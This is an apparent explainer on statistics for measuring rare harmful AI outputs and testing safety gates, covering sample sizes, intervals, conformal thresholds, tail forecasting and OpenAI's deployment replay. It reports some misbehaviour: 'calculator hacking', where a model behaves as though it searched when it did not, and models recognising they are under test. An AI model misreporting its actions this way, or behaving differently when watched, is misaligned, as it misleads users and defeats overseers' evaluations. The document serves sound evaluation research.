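The statistician chooses λ to reduce the variance. When λ is zero, the method ignores the grader, so a poor grader does little damage. In the running example, the best λ is about 0.16, and the grader helps about as much as 18% more human labels would. That gain is small for a grader that has 95% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate and would look excellent on a balanced test.

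### OpenAI's estimates of mental-health emergencies

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that were the true rate, a detector that caught every such message but also wrongly flagged 0.01% of the others would flag about 200 messages per million, twice the true number.

OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers and that its estimates may change materially. It also says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases. The post gives no error rates for the detection system, so outsiders can't correct the figures or judge how far off they might be.

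Bad responses are rarer than signs of distress. If ChatGPT responded badly to 5% of the messages showing signs of psychosis or mania, those bad responses would affect only 1 in 200,000 messages overall. OpenAI reports how much bad responses declined after it updated GPT-5, both in real traffic and on automated tests, but not how common they were in real traffic before the update.

| Area | Fall in undesired responses in real traffic | Undesired responses on the automated test, before and after | Fall on the test |
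|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 73% to 8% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% to 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% to 3% | 94% |

The tests consist of difficult conversations, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that their error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI built the tests for psychosis and emotional reliance around cases where existing models weren't giving ideal responses. Selecting past failures can exaggerate an improvement, which may partly explain why error rates fell more on those two tests than in real traffic.

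The reported falls in undesired responses in real traffic could be too large or too small. If the grader wrongly marked a steady share of good responses as undesired, the true improvement would be larger than OpenAI reported. If the updated model's answers contained phrases that made the grader more likely to pass them, such as referrals to a crisis line, but were otherwise no better, the true improvement would be smaller.

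Human labels would still leave some uncertainty, even on a subject as ordinary as coffee orders. In Zhang, Wang and Lei's study, two annotators independently labeled 80 of the conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9, with only 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. They agreed on 90% of conversations, but mostly because defects were rare. Two people marking conversations at random at the same rates would have agreed on 74%.

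The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If every response has one correct rating, and clinicians make mistakes independently and equally often on good and bad responses, 75% agreement would mean that each clinician is right about 85% of the time. If the true rate of undesired responses fell from 10% to 3.5%, a decline of 65%, one such clinician's ratings would show a decline of only about 21%. The Rogan–Gladen formula could correct the rates for these mistakes. It couldn't help if clinicians disagreed because they had different views of good care, since there would be no single true rate to recover.

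## How many cases a test needs

If a team labels 3,000 random conversations and finds no harmful ones, it can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 1,000. In the running example, the rate is about 1 in 1,000 even without the intervention, so finding no harmful conversations in a smaller sample would be weak evidence that the gate and fix had prevented anything.

### The rule of three

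If a share h of cases is harmful, the chance that n independent cases include none is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on h is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives h ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for judging reports of zero complications in more than 30 patients. The University of York's *single event* describes a stricter version, in which the chance of seeing no events falls to 2.5% and the bound is about 3.7/n.

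The rule also applies to missed harm. A gate that catches all 100 harmful cases in a test could still miss up to 3% of such cases, and it would have to catch all of about 300 to show a recall of at least 99%. The rule also gave the upper limit of about 590 misses in the analysis based on the audit of 5,000 unflagged conversations described earlier.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to public benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would get this clean result 59% of the time. The result is also weak evidence that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%, since it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Benchmarks can still detect more common harms. If a harm occurs on 1% of prompts, 299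 prompts are enough to reduce the chance of a false clean result to 5%. All these rates describe the benchmark's own prompts, so they are weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

An experiment can also produce a misleading zero without anyone noticing. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how models respond when a tool fails at random. At the three lowest failure rates, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, each batch had only 50 trials, and the tool did not fail in any of the 90 batches. On a graph, these results looked as if the effect disappeared at low failure rates.

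### Certifying a low false-positive rate

To show with 95% confidence that a gate's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a team needs 2,995 benign cases with no alarms. If none of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest triggered an alarm, the team could conclude only that the rate is below 1.2% on prompts of that kind. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the example gate would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009% for half its flags to be correct, and showing this with the same confidence would take about 33,000 benign cases with no alarms.

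A gate can meet the standard and still fail this test. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without an alarm. A larger test that allows some alarms is less likely to fail such a gate.

| Alarms allowed | Benign cases needed | Chance that a gate with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,700 | 31% |
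| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 77% |

The team has to choose the row before it sees the results. If it starts with 2,995 cases and adds more after each alarm, it gives a bad gate several chances to pass.

### Why the usual interval fails

The most common confidence interval for a proportion treats the estimate as normally distributed:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(estimate × (1 − estimate) / n)

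With no events, the estimate and the width of the interval are both zero, which implies certainty that the behavior never occurs. With 2 events in 3,000 cases, the interval runs from −0.03% to 0.16%, although a rate can't be negative. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no events, so the nominal 95% interval misses the true rate at least 37% of the time.

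The exact replacement is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing so few events, and its lower end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing so many. For 2 events in 3,000, it runs from 0.008% to 0.24%. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time but are often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is an approximation that is usually narrower. For the same data, it runs from 0.018% to 0.24%.

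*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares these methods on simulated evaluations with up to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that initially treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. That assumption is reasonable for a model's accuracy but poor for rare harm. After 1,000 cases with no events, the Bayesian 95% interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.37%, which excludes a rate of 1 in 100,000 even though the data are consistent with it. The Clopper–Pearson interval is safer for rare harm.

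### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control corrects for the optimism that comes from choosing a threshold on test data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to a gate that scores an answer or conversation as it unfolds and raises an alarm the first time the safety score falls below a threshold. With n benign calibration cases, the method chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

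(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

The added 1 allows for the next benign case causing an alarm. An alarm at any step counts against the whole case, so the target already accounts for errors accumulating over a long conversation.

For a target of 0.1%, the formula needs only 999 benign cases, a third as many as the rule of three, because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the average false-positive rate below the target across many teams that each calibrate on their own sample, but an individual team's rate may still exceed it. If a team sets the threshold just beyond the most suspicious of 999 benign cases, there is a 37% chance that the gate's true rate is above 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, this version again needs at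 least 2,995 cases.

Both versions assume that future benign cases resemble the calibration cases. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on how much the guarantee weakens if they don't. When the two distributions differ by at most one percentage point in the probability they give to any set of cases, the bound on the false-positive rate rises by one point. This raises a 1% bound to 2%, and a 0.1% bound to 1.1%, which is eleven times the target. A small increase in the share of benign traffic that looks alarming could therefore break a strict guarantee.

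The guarantee doesn't cover recall either. Bista and colleagues used 2,000 legitimate emails to calibrate detectors of phishing and spam, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. When prompted for a probability, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values. Conformal calibration reduced its false-positive rate from 4.0% with an ordinary threshold to 0.8%, but its recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o gave only 10 values, and its recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4% because the next available threshold was much stricter than necessary. In a separate test with randomly sampled answers, averaging three scores per email gave 105 different values and a recall of 73.2%. Developers who use a prompted model as a gate may therefore need finer scores before they can set a strict threshold.

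Schirmer and colleagues' results don't show how well the method works at the low false-positive rates that rare harm requires. One of their experiments tried false-positive targets from 5% to 50%. The news article *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports that, with a false-alarm limit of 20%, the monitor caught almost 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset and 32% of harmful conversations in another. If harm occurred in 1 in 1,000 cases and the gate's false-positive rate were 20%, only 0.5% of the cases it flagged would be harmful, even if it caught 99.5% of the harmful cases.

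### Comparing traffic with and without the fix

To find out whether a fix reduces harm, a team can compare two random samples, one with the fix and one without. If h₁ and h₂ are the rates of harm in the two arms, the number of cases needed in each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

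In the running example, the pipeline reduces harm from 0.1% to 0.037% of all conversations. Detecting this reduction takes about 27,000 labeled conversations per arm, which would contain about 27 harmful ones without the fix and 10 with it. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, detecting the same 63% reduction would take about 270,000 per arm. These figures assume correct labels. With the imperfect model grader from the previous section, even the first comparison would take about 250,000 conversations per arm.

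Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% in the rate of a behavior takes 4,670 prompts per arm. Most safety tests are far smaller. The eight benchmark suites in the study have between 250 and 2,100 prompts, and their power to detect that fall ranges from 15% to 59%.

### Labeling only the flagged cases

The previous section suggested labeling only the flagged conversations to limit grader errors. Doing so also greatly reduces the number of labels needed. The team runs the gate in both arms but applies the fix in only one.

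| | All conversations | Flagged conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful without the fix | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| Harmful with the fix | 0.037% | 2.5% |
| Conversations screened per arm | about 27,000 | about 21,600 |
| Conversations labeled per arm | about 27,000 | about 235 |

This reduces labeling by a factor of about 115. The traffic needed falls much less, because the gate still has to screen about 92 conversations for each one it flags. It falls somewhat because the conversations the gate misses, which add noise equally to both arms, are excluded from the comparison. With so few harmful cases, the formula slightly underestimates the number needed, and a standard correction raises it from 235 to about 270.

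Multiplying the 5.8-point difference by the flag rate of 1.089% shows that, across all traffic, the intervention prevents 630 harmful outcomes per million conversations. This assumes that the intervention leaves unflagged conversations untouched. That may not hold if the unit is a single message, since a fix applied to one message can change everything the user and model write afterwards. Attackers who see an attempt fail may also rephrase the next one so that the gate misses it, in which case the flagged cases would show the benefit but not the new harm.

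Showing that the fix does more good than harm takes more labels than showing that it works. About 216 of the 235 flagged conversations would be benign, and the fix would damage the answers in about 11 of them. The 95% interval for the damage rate would run from about 3% to 9%. If a damaged answer is as bad as a harmful outcome, the fix breaks even at a damage rate of 6.3%, which is inside that interval, so the team couldn't tell whether the fix did more good than harm. To show with 80% power that a true damage rate of 5% is below 6.3%, the team would need about 2,550 benign flagged conversations.

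### Testing the same cases twice

A team that can replay conversations can run the same flagged cases with and without the fix. McNemar's test then uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. Let b be the number of cases that are harmful only without the fix, and c the number that are harmful only with it. If the fix has no effect, each differing pair is equally likely to count toward b or c. With six differing pairs, all in the fix's favor, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.03. For larger counts, the team can compare (b − c)² / (b + c) with 3.84, the 5% cutoff.

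In the running example, the fix repairs 5.8% of flagged cases and makes none newly harmful. About 135 flagged cases would give an 80% chance of finding at least six repairs. Each case needs two labels, so the test needs 270 labels, compared with 470 for two separate samples. If 1% of cases became harmful only with the fix, and repairs rose to 6.8% to keep the same net improvement, the test would need about 180 cases. Random variation between runs can produce such cases even when the fix itself causes no harm.

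Pairing helps because a difficult case tends to be difficult in both runs, and comparing the runs case by case removes that shared difficulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Wang's finding that paired analysis can be several times more powerful. The benefit disappears if the two outcomes are unrelated.

### When many cases come from one source

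The calculations so far treat every case as independent. If many cases come from one user or one attack template, their outcomes tend to be similar, and each additional case provides less information. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If each user contributed five flagged conversations and the correlation were 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2 and the team would need about 517 conversations per arm instead of 235.

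Attack templates can be much worse. Suppose testers write 30 templates and make 100 versions of each. If all versions of a template succeed or fail together, the 3,000 prompts count as only 30 independent cases. If no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate would then be about 10%, instead of 0.1%.

Kaur treats the design effect as a rough guide and warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own underlying rate. Another is to resample whole clusters, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does with questions and their paraphrases. Resampling can't help when the original sample contains no events, because every new sample also contains none.

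Ignoring clusters and other sources of noise can make results look more precise than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A team whose standard errors are that far off would need roughly three to six times as many cases to get the precision it thought it had.

Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 as an example of unclear units. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%, but the card omits the share of answers that were more harmful, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur also argues that an attacker who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would have to carry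 nothing over from the first.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

Importance sampling makes rare outputs common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate the chance that a model answers a particular prompt harmfully. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sample from that copy, and weight each harmful answer by

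probability under the original model / probability under the steered model

If the steered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to produce a harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of one. Weighting labeled conversations by their chance of selection uses the same idea. The method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

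Angell and colleagues also found that a prompt may look safe in one run but produce a harmful answer in another. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful prompts when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each prompt 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

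The method needs access to the model's weights and relies on a judge model to recognize harm. The comparison with ordinary sampling excluded prompts that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so it doesn't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below 1 in a billion. Estimates for individual prompts also don't give the rate of harm in traffic unless the prompts are representative of that traffic.

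Multilevel splitting estimates a small probability by multiplying larger ones. If a tenth of prompts exceed a first level of severity, and a tenth of the prompts that exceed each level also exceed the next, then 1 in 10,000 exceeds the fourth. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, repeatedly keep the most severe prompts and search for variations that are at least as severe. Their method needs only the model's answers and uses as few as 200 evaluations. They tested it on excessively long and repetitive answers, using artificial prompts, and say that the probabilities aren't estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

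### Forecasting from the highest scores

A test of a million prompts would probably miss a failure that occurs on one prompt in 100 million, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred such failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures like this from prompts that came close to causing one.

They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability e, the chance that the model shows the behavior in response to it, and convert it to a score:

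ψ = −log(−log e)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that at the high end, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ often falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line, aψ + b, to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts in deployment, they extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds:

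ψ = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In most tests, they measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), which suggests that some were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when prompts in deployment differ from those in the evaluation.

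*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a later test that went worse. It used real prompts that WildChat's moderation data marked as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts, each based on only 44 prompts, were too low for all eleven models. At each model's worst deployment size, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. In a separate analysis with 5,000 prompts per forecast, the forecasts for four of five other measures, including toxicity and answer length, were too high on average.

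Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three main sources. The highest test scores contain random noise, which more prompts or a better fitting method can only partly reduce. The tail may also curve instead of following a straight line. And deployment may include a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test missed, in which case the line describes only the safer kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. On toxic WildChat prompts, a version of this training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

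A gate could make this third problem more common. If it catches the prompts that most obviously lead to harm, the worst remaining failures will come from unusual prompts that it doesn't recognize, and a small test may contain none of them. A forecast for the whole pipeline would need the probability that an answer is harmful after both the gate and the fix have run. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Schwarzer and Niekum tested such a forecast.

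## Measuring the whole pipeline in live or replayed traffic

Developers can learn more from real traffic than from stored test cases, which can't show how often a service will need its gate next month or how users will react once the gate starts acting. Studies of real traffic range from ones that users never notice to experiments that withhold the intervention from some flagged cases.

### Shadow deployment

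In shadow deployment, the gate scores live traffic but users still receive the model's ordinary answers. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual first step in deploying a new model. In the running example, the gate would flag about 1.1% of the million conversations. People could label flagged conversations to measure precision and audit the rest to estimate the true-positive rate. Every ordinary answer is on record, so the selective labels problem doesn't arise. The repair and damage rates stay unknown unless the team also runs the fix in the background and stores the results.

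A shadow run can reveal false alarms that nobody thought to test for. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a detector for fabricated content in a live AI agent system. On the first day, a rule meant to catch repeated boilerplate flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. In normal operation, that false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers changed the rule to ignore such fields, and the detector then raised no flags for 26 days.

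The clean run is modest evidence that false alarms are rare. By the rule of three, they could still occur on up to about 11% of days. Because the detector flagged nothing, the run also gave no estimate of precision. The evidence that the detector catches anything comes from six offline test cases.

A gate doesn't protect anyone during a shadow run, and it is tested on people who have no reason to evade it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore needed paid attackers as well as a month of shadow traffic.

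### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Replay uses past conversations instead of live ones. Developers cut a conversation off after one of the user's messages and have a model answer that message again. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, used this method to forecast how often new GPT-5-series models would misbehave after release. They did not forecast the effect of a gate or a fix.

Before releasing each new model, OpenAI sampled user messages uniformly from ChatGPT conversations with the previous model and generated the next answer with the new one. An automated audit searched the answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking then labeled the answers for 20 known categories. Eleven of these were disallowed content, such as extremism, and most of the others were problems such as inventing facts. After release, the same graders measured how often each category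 occurred in real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It excludes Enterprise and API traffic, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Across 60 forecasts, one for each category in each of three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The average error was a factor of 1.75. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, an error of 1.5 times would mean a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

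The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

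Disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and OpenAI's challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so they predicted no change. Across all 27 changes, including smaller ones, replay was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

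Assuming that each rate would stay the same was a stronger baseline. For GPT-5.4, replay did better than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Replay was more useful when rates changed, doing better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered. According to the paper, the team improved its replay system and revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the results.

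A forecast can match the measured rate even when both are wrong, because the same graders labeled the replayed and the real answers. At a rate as low as GPT-5.4's 3.7 unsafe answers about self-harm per 100,000, most of the answers counted as unsafe could be false positives.

Replay also reduces the risk that a model behaves well because it recognizes a test. When separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified conversations as real use or evaluation, they labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of those from alignment tests. The rate in replay was much closer to that in real use. A reply to the forum version of the work by Williams and colleagues suggests that failing tools make models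 suspect a test in both replay and real use.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance but would be a weak basis for a release decision. WildChat's conversations were collected in 2023 and 2024 from users of earlier ChatGPT models, so they may be less informative about other companies' products.

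OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehavior has to be more common than that to be discovered. With 700,000 conversations, the paper puts the limit at about 1 in 35,000, assuming that the audit finds any new type that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking, which the audit would have found before GPT-5.1's release.

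### Replaying a gate and a fix

The same method could test a gated intervention, with the model held constant:

1. Sample recent conversations up to a user's message and generate the model's ordinary answer.
2. Run the gate on every case and store its score.
3. Run the fix on the flagged cases, and redraw the ordinary answer for them as the rerun control.
4. Have a grader label each version without knowing how the system produced it, and audit a sample of the unflagged cases.

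Measuring the whole pipeline would assign cases to all six outcomes in the proportions found in real traffic, so the team could estimate every rate. The team could also use the stored scores to compare thresholds, provided it ran the fix on some cases that scored below the current threshold.

If a replay understated harm by the same factor with and without the intervention, its estimate of the percentage reduction in harm would still be right, but its estimates of precision and the number of harmful outcomes prevented would be too low. If it understated the running example's prevalence by OpenAI's median error, giving 1 in 1,500, the gate's precision would appear to be 5.7% instead of 8.3%. That is below the 6.7% the fix needs to break even with equal weights, so the team would wrongly reject the intervention. If the replay understated prevalence by a factor of 21, the precision would appear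 to be 0.4%.

The team also has to consider which safeguards were active when users wrote the logged messages. If an earlier gate refused a request, the user's next message was a response to that refusal, and the user might not have sent it without the gate.

### What replay leaves out

This kind of replay stops after one answer, so it misses what happens when users retry. Suppose the pipeline stops 63% of attempts to get a phishing email, and a user keeps rephrasing the request until one attempt works or three have failed. If the attempts are independent, the pipeline stops all three only 25% of the time, but a replay of first attempts would still show 63%. Replay can also overstate the harm of wrongful refusals, since a biologist who is wrongly refused may rephrase the question and get a good answer a minute later.

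In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. This is only weak evidence that simulating one turn is enough to test a fix, because a refusal changes a conversation more abruptly than a new model in the same series usually does.

The earlier turns in a replayed conversation can also be misleading. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 by having it continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Anthropic says this measures whether the model can recover, not how likely it is to respond well from the start. Similarly, a replay that starts mid-conversation can't capture the benefit of a gate that would have acted ten messages earlier.

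Some interventions depend on more than the current conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. A replay would have to restore those notes as they were when the original conversation took place. OpenAI also compared answers in everyday chats with and without the notes and found no meaningful user preference. This is a useful check for whether the notes make everyday answers worse, although an average preference can hide a few much worse answers.

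Agent traffic is harder to replay because tool calls can have real effects that are unsafe to repeat. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra resources, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

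A gate and fix would be harder to simulate, because a fix that blocks a command is meant to make the agent take a very different path, and the original session is less useful when it does. A simulated tool response can also look realistic to a judge model without matching what the real tool would have returned.

### Auditing a pipeline that is already running

A team can audit live conversations instead of simulating them. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Ash has a classifier that detects signs of suicide risk or self-harm and displays crisis resources. The conversational model can also offer those resources. The researchers ran a separate judge model four times on every conversation, and psychologists reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but the classifier did not.

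The psychologists confirmed 80 conversations with a risk that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the conversational model had provided crisis resources anyway, so those misses count as benign here. The model might also have provided resources without the classifier's help in many of the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged. Because the psychologists reviewed only the classifier's misses, the audit shows how the whole system performed but not how much the classifier added.

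Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800, and excluding those raises the rate to at least 0.56%. Both figures leave out cases the judge missed, and for half of the sample the psychologists saw only conversations the judge had flagged at least three times out of four. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash.

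### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, or canary deployment, the new system handles a small share of traffic, and developers increase that share if early results are good. Comparing harm before and after gives the net effect of the whole pipeline, including some of the ways users react, but doesn't show whether a disappointing result came from the gate or the fix.

The comparison also assumes that nothing else changed. In the running example, the intervention cuts harm from 1,000 conversations per million to 370. If prevalence rose by half during the rollout, 555 harmful conversations per million would remain, and the fall would appear to be 45% instead of 63%. If prevalence halved, it would appear to be 82%.

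Changes like these are common. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this variation. Companies also tend to introduce several safeguards together. Around the time of the GPT-5 update described earlier, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. These measures may also have contributed to the reported fall in undesired responses about mental health.

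One remedy is to measure the trend before the change and check whether later results depart from it. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) did this for comment removals in the ChangeMyView discussion community. It also used variation in how long moderators took to act. In both analyses, people broke fewer rules after a removal. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, point out that the delay-based analysis doesn't work for automatic systems, which act at once. A better remedy for a gate is to choose its first users at random and compare them with everyone else over the same weeks.

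### Randomizing the fix among flagged cases

A more focused trial runs the gate on everyone but randomly withholds the fix from some of the people it flags. The share of untreated flagged cases that turn out to be harmful gives the gate's precision. Comparing treated and untreated cases shows how much harm the fix prevents and how much damage it causes when real users react to it. Harmful cases that the gate misses still need a separate audit because the trial only compares flagged cases.

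Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, ran a live trial with 219,052 Twitter users. When a classifier flagged a reply as offensive just before posting, half of the users saw a prompt that let them edit or delete it. The gate was precise, since annotators judged 95% of a sample of flagged replies to be toxic. The prompt's apparent effectiveness depended on the measure used.

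| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompted replies that users canceled or revised | 31% |
| Prompted replies that users canceled or made less offensive | 17% |
| Fall in offensive replies sent per user | 6.4% |

The first figure overstates the benefit because many revisions changed nothing or only replaced letters with asterisks. The last is lower mainly because most offensive replies never led to a prompt. Users in the control group sent an average of 6.2 offensive replies each, of which only about 2.1 qualified for a prompt, and the trial allowed at most two prompts per user per day. Even the 6.4% may be slightly too high, because the classifier that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies, and an asterisk could have kept an offensive reply from being counted.

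Katsaros and colleagues randomized users instead of individual replies, which mattered because the prompt changed what people wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer prompted users wrote a second qualifying reply and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. If each reply had been randomized separately, these later effects would also have changed replies in the control group. The prompt also became less effective with repetition, as users became more likely to post the reply unchanged, and a trial of a few days would have missed this decline.

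### When withholding a fix is acceptable

Suppose the team in the running example withholds the fix from a tenth of flagged conversations. Of those 1,089 conversations, 90 are harmful, and the fix would have repaired 63 of them. The trial therefore causes 63 more harmful outcomes per million conversations and avoids about 50 spoiled answers. If the two count equally, the net harm is very small. If a harmful outcome is as bad as 100 spoiled answers, the net harm is equivalent to 6,250 spoiled answers.

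Random withholding is easiest to defend when the team doesn't know whether the fix does more good than harm, and when the possible harm is minor. Twitter's trial was a fairly good candidate because the control group lost no protection it already had, although other people still received the offensive replies. When a user is suicidal or asks about biological weapons, withholding the fix even once could lead to deaths, and a developer with good evidence that the fix works would struggle to justify doing so. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues add that malicious users could exploit the randomization to post harmful content.

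One alternative is to give every flagged case one of two fixes, such as a refusal or a transfer to a safer model. This shows which fix works better, but not how much either improves on doing nothing. If both repair 70% of harmful cases, the trial will show no difference, just as it would if neither worked.

Another option is to randomize only near the gate's threshold, which statisticians call a tie-breaker design. In the simplest version, described in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021), everyone above a band of scores gets the treatment, everyone below it does not, and those within it are assigned at random. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) presents the design as a trade-off between statistical and ethical aims, and mentions its use in offering remedial English to new university students.

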